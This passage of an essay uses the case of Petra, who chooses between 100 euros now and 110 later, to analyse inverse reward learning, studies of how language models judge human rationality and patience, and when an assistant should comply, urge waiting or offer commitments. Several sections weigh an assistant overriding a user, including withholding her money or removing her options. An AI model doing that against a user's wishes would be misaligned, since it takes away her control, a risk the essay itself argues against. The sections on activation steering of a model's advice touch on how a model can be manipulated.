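Doubting Petra changes her behaviour as she learns more about the payer. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people have already learned what they need to know. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer when people are still learning, such as someone who tries many kinds of films before discovering that they love thrillers.

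If we assume only that the person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero over time, an observer can do almost as well as the person by copying the person's last choice. But the observer can't work out how strongly the person prefers one option to another. Someone who always picks the first option might like it much better than the rest, or might like all of them equally.

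The observer can learn more if the person chooses with softmax noise and their estimates of each option's value approach the truth. The observer can then recover the rewards by taking logarithms of how often the person picks each option. The average error shrinks as observations accumulate, even though the early choices reflected bad estimates.

Doubting Petra behaves much like this if the payer is reliable. Her estimate of the daily risk starts 2 percentage points too high and falls the longer the promise holds. It is too high by an average of about 0.6 points over a year of watching the payer, and about 0.1 points over ten years. The stubborn doubter's estimate stays 2 points too high, so the method would treat that error as part of what she wants. An observer that copies her last choice would take the 100 euros again.

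Biased Petra doesn't fit the model either. Her beliefs may be perfectly accurate from the start, but she keeps making the same mistake, and the model contains no preference for earlier rewards that could explain it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave it to later work to cover people with lasting limitations like hers.

### Allowing for every explanation that fits

When the data fit several reward functions, most methods choose one of them more or less arbitrarily and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set. The learner works out, for each thing it could do, how much it would lose under the least favourable reward function in the set. It then chooses the action x for which this worst loss is smallest:

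x = arg min over x′ of [max over r in R of L(r, x′)],

where R is the set of reward functions that fit and L(r, x′) is the loss from doing x′ if r is the true one. The worst loss that remains also tells the learner whether it knows enough to act. If that loss is too large, the learner needs more information.

This protects Petra only if her true reward function is in the set. Suppose the payer is certain to pay, the extra ten euros are worth ten euros to her on reflection, and she takes the 100 anyway. A learner that assumes she chooses perfectly excludes every reward function under which she would be better off waiting, including the true one. Lazzati and Metelli also allow for people whose choices fall short of the best option by up to a fixed amount. If that amount is ten euros or more, her true reward function stays in the set.

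This tolerance covers a mistaken belief, a changing belief and present bias equally well, as long as the resulting mistakes are no worse than the limit allows. But it doesn't help the learner identify which one is present, and a generous limit leaves a very large set of possibilities.

A learner could extend the approach by keeping a set of possible beliefs as well. If Petra's choices show that her present-bias factor times her estimate of the chance of payment is 0.85, and neither number can be above 1, her estimate lies between 85 and 100 percent. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 92.5 percent, which can't be more than 7.5 percentage points off. The method ignores how plausible each possibility is, so good evidence that she trusts the payer wouldn't change the answer unless it ruled out part of the range.

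### What language models assume about people

Someone who wants advice about an offer like Petra's may now ask a language model. Nobody gives the model separate settings for doubt and bias, so its interpretation of her behavior depends on what it learned in training about how people behave.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared the predictions of five models from 2024 with the choices people made in 9,831 decisions between gambles. When the models reasoned step by step, they tended to predict that people would take the gamble with the higher average payoff. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with that rule at 0.94, but people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o about monkeys instead of people, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual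 choices.

The models also had to make inferences in the other direction, working out what a person liked from the set of objects that person had chosen. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges, who also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Such close agreement makes a model's explanations sound sensible to people, but the model and the judges may be making the same mistake.

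If a model assumes that people maximise their average payoff, Petra must have a reason to turn down an extra ten euros. Doubt about the payer would be one, so the model might wrongly infer this doubt when Petra is actually biased. This is a guess, because the gambles involved no delays.

Later work suggests that a model could also make the opposite mistake. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models a wide range of experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. If a model judges others by its own answers, it may accept an unusual taste more readily than a mistaken belief, and so attribute Petra's choices to impatience when they come from doubt. Priyadarshini's *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* reports a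 further study in which models overestimated how rational people are in strategic situations.

Newer models' own gambles often follow average payoffs closely. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99 percent of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and 3 percent of the time when it was worth less. The older GPT-4o mini gambled 83 and 54 percent of the time, respectively. But Petra isn't told the odds and has to judge them from the payer's record. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that the choices of models built for conversation vary considerably when the odds are implicit. It also finds that a simple formula predicts the choices of models built for reasoning almost perfectly.

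Training on more realistic numbers might make models better at predicting people's choices. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a language model trained to calculate average payoffs. Its internal representations best predicted how people choose between gambles, and between earlier and later rewards, when probabilities and amounts appeared in its training data as often as they do in real life.

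The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between standard and premium products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than for a practical purpose. People shift in the same direction, supposedly because they start to care more about quality and less about price. Only 26 percent of model-prompt combinations showed both changes. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effect. What a model infers about Petra could therefore depend on whether she says she wants the 100 euros for a treat or for the rent, even if she says nothing about the payer.

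### How language models choose between now and later

Language models seem to be more patient than people when they answer such questions themselves. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, report hyperbolic discount rates below 0.005 a day for the models, compared with about 0.013 for people. A model with a rate of 0.005 would value 110 euros in a week at about 106 euros today, so it would wait in both of Petra's choices. Step-by-step reasoning made a small model more present-biased and a somewhat larger one more patient.

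But patience is only useful if the reward arrives in time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the smaller sum could meet. The small model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose the smaller sum at least 95 percent of the time. A model that fails this test might well tell doubting Petra to hold out for money that won't come, since it fails to account for the deadline even when the prompt gives the dates.

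Prompts can also change how a model chooses between earlier and later rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that two reasoning models chose later rewards when told to think about the future, but only partly adapted their choices to who the person was or where they lived. People in different places may have very different reasons to doubt a promise, so an assistant that gives them all the same advice will sometimes mistake a reasonable doubt for impatience.

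In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) tested advice more directly. They told the model Qwen3-32B that a user could have one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years, and asked which the user should choose. On average, the model switched to recommending the later sum when it was about 2.7 times the immediate one. Mráz and Shenk could move this figure down to 1.1 or up to 8.3 by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, without changing what the user had said.

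The prompts did not say who was offering the money, which a careful adviser would have wanted to know. Yet the model answered "it depends" in only 0.15 percent of all cases, and in none of the 768 cases where Mráz and Shenk did not alter its internal activity. This is weak evidence about how assistants behave in practice, because the prompts asked for an answer of only a few words and the researchers had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning.

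None of these experiments tests whether a model asks about the payer's reliability before calling a choice impulsive. To test this directly, researchers could give a model Petra's two answers and ask why she gave them, varying only what they tell it about the payer. They would tell it nothing in one version, that the payer had missed 3 of 20 payments in another, and that the payer had kept all 98 of its promises in a third. They could then count how often the model asks about the payer when it has no information, and check whether its explanation changes when it has some.

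## How an assistant should act when both explanations remain possible

Suppose Petra tells an assistant to accept the 100 euros today, and the assistant can't tell whether she doubts the payer or is present-biased. It could obey, or urge her to wait a week for the 110. The better choice depends on how likely each explanation is and how much harm a mistake would do. But the assistant usually has other options, and some of them can't hurt Petra whichever explanation is true.

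### When urging her to wait pays off

In the simplest case, either Petra's doubt about the payer is accurate, or the payment is certain and she is biased. If the hazard averages 2 percent a day, the promise has an 88 percent chance of surviving the week. The 110 euros are then worth 96.5 on average, so urging her to wait costs her 3.5 euros. If she is biased and the payment is certain, urging her to wait gains her 10 euros.

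Let p be the probability that she is biased. Urging her pays off on average if

10p > 3.5(1 − p), which means p > 3.5/13.5 = 0.26.

So the assistant should urge Petra to wait even if it thinks doubt is more than twice as likely as bias. This assumes that she follows the advice, is risk-neutral and, if biased, would prefer the 110 on reflection. The threshold for urging her to wait changes a lot when these assumptions change.

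| Change to the example | Urging pays off if the probability of bias is above |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| An accurate doubt means a 15% risk of non-payment | 39% |
| An accurate doubt means a 30% risk of non-payment | 70% |
| Petra has square-root utility | 62% |
| Doubters follow the advice half the time, biased people one time in ten | 64% |

The last row could easily be realistic, because a doubter may take the advice as a sign that the assistant has checked the payer, while a biased person may agree with all of it and still take the money.

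Petra might also have a steady taste for earlier money. If she trusts the payer, values the later 110 euros at 96.5 euros now, and stands by that on reflection, then urging her to wait costs her 3.5 euros by her own standards. The assistant should count this possibility as a reason against urging her to wait, along with the possibility that she doubts the payer and is right to.

### What a question is worth

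If the two explanations are equally likely, urging Petra to wait gains 3.25 euros on average. An assistant that knew the truth would urge her only if she were biased, and would gain 5 euros on average. Knowing for certain why she is impatient is therefore worth 1.75 euros. It would be worth most, about 2.6 euros, if the probability of bias were at the threshold of 26 percent.

Real answers are worth much less. If Petra's answer is right 80 percent of the time, it is worth only 0.40 euros. Below 74 percent, it is worth nothing, because the assistant would urge her to wait whatever she said. It is also worth nothing if biased Petra gives doubt as an excuse half the time, because the probability of bias after an answer that expresses doubt would still be one in three, which is above the threshold.

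When only 10 euros are at stake, the assistant should ask Petra only if the question takes very little of her time. It has more reason to ask when the sums are a hundred times larger, or when she will face many similar offers and the answer will help with all of them.

### What the assistant knows about the payer

The calculation above assumes that people who doubt a payer are right to do so, and that present-biased people deal with safe payers. But Petra might doubt a payer that is certain to pay, or be biased when the payer is risky.

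| | The payer is certain to pay | There is a 12% risk of non-payment |
|---|---|---|
| Petra doubts the payer | Waiting gains 10 euros, and evidence about the payer would help her | Waiting loses 3.5 euros, and she is right to take the 100 |
| Petra is biased | Waiting gains 10 euros, and she could use help keeping to a plan | Waiting loses 3.5 euros, so her bias happens to lead to the better choice |

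Unless Petra has a steady preference for earlier money, whether she should wait depends only on how reliable the payer is. The reason for her impatience determines only what kind of help would work. If an assistant knows the payment is safe but not why she is impatient, it can offer help suited to each explanation.

If the assistant doesn't know how risky the payer is, Petra's impatience may be useful evidence of that risk. Suppose half of all payers are certain to pay and the other half have a 12 percent risk of not paying. Petra has dealt with this payer before and knows which kind it is. If she is unbiased, she takes the 100 euros only from a risky payer, but if she is biased, she always takes it. Before she chooses, the assistant should expect her to gain 3.25 euros by waiting.

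Suppose that 30 percent of people like Petra are biased, and she takes the 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the payer is risky rises from 50 to 77 percent. Waiting would lose about 0.4 euros on average, so the assistant should do as she says. If more than 35 percent of people like her were biased, her choice would be weaker evidence of risk, and waiting would still be better.

Computer scientists study this kind of problem with assistance games, in which a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized these games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their paper *The Off-Switch Game* considers a machine that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it should act. Within their model, the machine never does worse by letting a perfectly rational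 person decide. If the person makes mistakes, the best choice depends on how much the person knows that the machine doesn't, and on how often the person errs.

In the example of the two kinds of payer, letting Petra decide gains 5(1 − b) euros on average, where b is the probability that she is biased. Making her wait regardless gains 3.25 euros. The two gains are equal when b is 35 percent.

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) argues that a machine can do better than simple obedience by inferring what an imperfect person wants, but may do worse if its model of the person is wrong. If the assistant thinks half of people are biased when only 10 percent are, it overrides Petra and gains 3.25 euros on average instead of 4.5. If it thinks 10 percent are biased when half are, it obeys her and gains 2.5 instead of 3.25. The first mistake costs more, so an assistant has some reason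 to lean towards obeying when it is very unsure how common bias is. The paper also favours erring on the side of obedience.

This reason for deferring no longer applies if the assistant already knows that the payment is safe. Petra may still know other things that the assistant doesn't, for example that her rent is due tomorrow.

### Options other than complying or urging

The assistant could show Petra the payer's record. If the payer is safe and she had doubted it, she now waits and gains 10 euros. If the payer is risky, she takes the 100 as before. If she is biased, the record makes no difference, and she loses only the time it takes to read it.

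A guarantee could help the assistant learn why Petra is impatient, but it may be too expensive to be worth buying. If the risk really is 12 percent, a guarantor would have to charge about 13.5 euros to break even. That would leave her with 96.5 euros, so she would do better to take the 100. A guarantee is worth buying only if it costs less than 10 euros, which might happen if the guarantor knows the payer is safer than she thinks or can make the payer pay.

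It may be cheaper for the assistant to ask the payer to deposit the 110 euros with a third party for the week. A payer that has the money can do this at little cost, and if it refuses, Petra can still take the 100. She might also ask the payer to keep the 100 available all week, so that she can wait and take it if she hears bad news. That helps if she doubts the payer and the news comes in time, but if she is present-biased, she would take the 100 at once.

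Lazzati and Metelli propose another approach, a worst-case rule that minimises the largest possible loss. Complying could cost 10 euros and urging 3.5, so the rule favours urging. If Petra can divide the money, she could take 26 euros now and leave the other 74 to grow to 81.4 in a week. She would then be about 2.6 euros short of the best choice under either explanation.

Lazzati and Metelli note that the safest estimate of someone's rewards may not be one of the reward functions that fit the data. Similarly, dividing the money isn't the best choice under either explanation. Because the rule ignores probabilities, an assistant that couldn't divide the money would urge Petra to wait even if her doubt had a 95 percent chance of being accurate, at an average cost of 2.8 euros.

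The table shows Petra's average gain in euros under each policy, compared with taking the 100. We assume the help is free, she believes accurate information, and any bad news arrives in time.

| What the assistant does | Accurate doubt | False doubt about a safe payer | Bias, with a safe payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuades her to wait | −3.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Persuades her to divide the money | −2.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
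| Shows her the payer's record | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Asks the payer for a deposit | 10 if it agrees, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gets the payer to keep the 100 available | 8.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Has offered her a commitment in advance | 0 if she declined | 0 if she declined | 10 if she accepted |

The last four policies never leave Petra worse off than complying would, and the assistant can combine them. But if Petra is biased, only the commitment helps her without overriding what she asks for, and she has to accept it before the 100 euros become immediate. That makes it too late to use a commitment for today's offer, but she can still accept one for the choice between 100 euros on day 30 and 110 on day 37. She may also decline a commitment that would help her, or accept one that won't, as many of the gym members did.

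### Commitment against flexibility

A commitment can also do harm if circumstances change. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the payer will collapse before day 37, and that Petra would hear about it by day 30, in time to take the 100 euros. If the assistant has removed that option, she gets nothing in that case. Doubting Petra loses 2 euros on average, because she would have waited anyway unless the news was bad. Biased Petra gains 7.8 euros on average, because she would otherwise always have taken the 100.

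Removing the option is therefore worthwhile if the probability of bias is above 20 percent. With a 5 percent chance of collapse, that threshold rises to 53 percent. If the chance of collapse is above 1 in 11, removing the option makes Petra worse off even if she is biased.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study this trade-off for a person who decides in advance which options to leave open, then learns how much they need money now, and then chooses. Beforehand, the person wants to maximise

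θU(c) + W(k),

but when the time comes they maximise

θU(c) + βW(k).

Here c is spending now, k is savings, and U and W are the satisfaction from each. θ measures how much the person needs money now, and β is the present-bias factor. Only the person knows θ. If others could check it, a contract could allow extra spending only when the person needed it, and the person would need no other flexibility.

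Amador and colleagues found that a person with only two possible levels of need should give up the choice entirely if β is no greater than the low level divided by the high one. Suppose money is worth 1.5 times as much to Petra when her boiler breaks. The ratio is 0.67, so she should keep the choice if β is 0.85 but give it up if β is 0.5. If her needs vary by only 10 percent, the ratio is 0.91, and she should give up the choice even if β is 0.85. A commitment is therefore most useful to someone whose bias is strong compared with how much their needs vary.

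Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of this result by showing that even with two levels of need, the best arrangement can include what economists call money-burning, such as a withdrawal fee that benefits nobody. The people who most need cash may be the ones who pay it.

A fee could work well for Petra. Suppose she agrees on day 0 to lose 5 euros if she takes the early payment on day 30. Biased Petra then compares 95 euros with 96.5 and waits. If she hears that the payer is about to collapse, or if her boiler breaks, she can still take the 95. With a 2 percent chance of collapse, the fee costs doubting Petra 0.1 euros on average and gains biased Petra 9.7. The fee is worthwhile if the probability of bias is above about 1 percent, compared with 20 percent for removing the option. But it has to be large enough to overcome the bias. With a β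 of 0.85, biased Petra would value the 110 at 93.5, so she would still take the 95.

When need can take any value within a range, Amador and colleagues show that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings, and that a stronger bias calls for a higher minimum. If the bias is weak, a minimum alone is the best arrangement for almost any pattern of needs. They explain that the impatience of someone with a moderate need looks like that of an unbiased person with a greater need, so they can make a case for spending more. But some people want to spend more than any possible need would justify, and they gain nothing worthwhile from the freedom to do so. The best minimum also restricts some people whose impatience a need could just about justify.

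An assistant could reason about doubt in a similar way. If it thinks that no reasonable estimate of the risk exceeds 30 percent, doubt could justify taking 100 euros today over 110 in a week, but not over 150. It could then leave the choice to Petra when the later sum is 110 euros, but question a decision to turn down 150.

### Which of Petra's choices should count

Amador and colleagues judge every arrangement by what the person wants beforehand. That makes sense if the later impatience is a mistake, but choices alone can't establish that it is.

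*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a criterion that doesn't depend on this judgment. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Biased Petra chooses the 110 on day 0 and the 100 on day 30, so neither is better by this criterion. Some people would trust her earlier choice because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because she could only appreciate the reward properly in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that her choices can't settle this disagreement.

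The criterion is more useful if Petra doubts the payer. Bernheim and Rangel define a person's options partly by what information the person has. If Petra takes the 100 before seeing the payer's record and waits after seeing it, the two choices don't conflict, and the assistant can follow the later, informed choice. If Petra is biased instead, the criterion still rules out picking the bank's 105 euros for her over the payer's 110 on the same date, because she never prefers the smaller sum when she trusts both the bank and the payer.

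The disagreement matters most when it changes what the assistant should do. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) studies people who stay with a default option, such as the pension savings rate their employer sets. These people act as if switching would be a lot of trouble, but the trouble may be real or they may just be inattentive. An observer can infer from their choices how much trouble switching appears to be, but not how much of it is real.

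At the firm that Goldin and Reck studied, the best policy was to get employees to choose a rate for themselves if less than 8 percent of the cost was real, or about 160 dollars for the typical employee. Above that threshold, the best policy was to set the default that the fewest people would want to change. In their model, if enough of the cost is real, forcing everyone to choose is the worst policy. But if the firm can't make people choose, the best default usually depends much less on how much of the cost is real. Goldin and Reck noted in *Rationalizations and mistakes* (2018) that the same uncertainty arises when people stick with an old health plan or don't claim benefits.

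Petra behaves as if waiting a week would cost her 13.5 euros, the difference between 110 and 96.5. Waiting is better for her if less than 74 percent of that is a real loss, whether from risk or from a taste she endorses. This threshold is equivalent to the earlier one, under which the assistant should urge her to wait if there is more than a 26 percent chance that the loss is only a bias.

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggest ways to decide when Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives no answer. A planner can give a weight to each view of what the person really wants and choose the policy with the best weighted average result. If the planner can't settle on weights, it can consider every plausible set and choose the policy whose worst average is highest. If policies have the same average result, a risk-averse planner should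 prefer those that are about equally good on every view. Naik and Reck find that extreme policies do badly by these standards, even though they can look attractive if the behaviour is a mistake. For Petra, removing the 100-euro option is more extreme than charging her a small fee to use it.

In one version of the present-bias model, giving equal weight to the person's view at each date leads to the same policy as taking the long-run view. At each date, the person gives extra weight only to that date, so the extra weights balance out. An assistant could therefore favour Petra's long-run plan without first deciding that her impatience is a mistake, but it would still have to decide that her views at different dates count equally.

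### The objection from paternalism

Someone might object that the assistant should get Petra the 100 euros because she asked for them. She is an adult, and she knows her own life better than it does. If the assistant steps in, it also relies on its own view of which choices are mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel point out that people who propose to improve on others' choices often leave such assumptions unstated, and ask for an explicit justification.

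One reply is that deferring to Petra still means choosing between her earlier and later preferences. Suppose she asks the assistant on day 0 to make sure she waits, and on day 30 she tells it to take the 100. It can't follow both requests. If it always follows the latest one, it favours what she wants in the moment over what she planned.

Asking Petra about her choice can also influence what she prefers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people like a medical treatment better when its description gives the survival rate instead of the death rate, although the odds are the same. If the assistant asks Petra whether she trusts the payer, it may create a doubt she didn't have or suggest an excuse. Asking how she would feel next week after taking the 100 might push her toward waiting.

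The assistant can't be neutral, but that doesn't entitle it to do whatever it thinks best. Petra can still take the 100 after the assistant shows her the payer's record, but not if it withholds the money. If it withholds the money and was wrong about her or the payer, she loses out. The objection is therefore much stronger against removing options than against giving her information.

It is also weaker if the assistant is holding Petra to a plan that she made and still endorses. She can say in advance which request the assistant should follow if her requests conflict, and which events, such as a broken boiler or bad news about the payer, would cancel the arrangement. If she has made no such plan, the assistant has little basis for calling her impatience a bias, so it should give her any useful information it has and then do as she says.

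### Temptation or uncertainty in privacy choices

Many people say they value their privacy but give away personal data for very little, which researchers call the privacy paradox. They may be giving in to an immediate reward, or they may not know enough about the risks to act on them. Here the uncertain later outcome is a harm rather than a payment, so people who doubt it will happen have less reason to protect themselves.

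Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, tested the two explanations with 357 people in the United States. Each could take a $5 coffee voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose immediately or a week later, after an email with more details about the website. Choosing later reduced the vouchers by a dollar in one group, and choosing immediately did so in another. Cofone reasoned that people who expected temptation would pay to choose immediately, while people who were uncertain would pay to wait.

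| Group | Private voucher, chosen now | Public voucher, chosen now | Chose to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Deciding later costs 1 dollar | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now costs 1 dollar | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that uncertainty is the main cause. Seventeen people paid a dollar to decide later, while 12 paid a dollar to commit to the private voucher. Charging for an early decision also raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while charging for a late decision lowered it by 7.

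This evidence is weak. The difference between 17 and 12 people could easily be due to chance. The 39-point rise may mostly show that people will wait a week to decide if it earns them a dollar. The share who waited also had much more room to rise from 22 percent than to fall. The charge changed the timing for about half of the people who would otherwise have decided now and about a third of those who would have decided later.

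The 12 people may not have been protecting themselves from temptation. In the same group, 35 people paid a dollar to choose the public voucher immediately, although they had no temptation to guard against. They probably just wanted to finish, and some of the 12 may have wanted the same. The vouchers also arrived a week after the second chance to choose, so the reward was never immediate. People who were naive about their present bias wouldn't have paid to commit.

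Cofone recommends different policies for each cause. Cooling-off periods and advance commitments would suit people who give in to temptation. People who are uncertain need clearer information about how companies will use their data, and a right to have it deleted later. But a right to deletion could also help someone who gave in to temptation and regrets it, and clearer information would do that person no harm. A binding commitment not to share data, however, could stop an uncertain person from using a service that turns out to be safe. A regulator who can't tell which explanation is right could therefore start with information and deletion, although deletion won't help much once other companies have copied the data.
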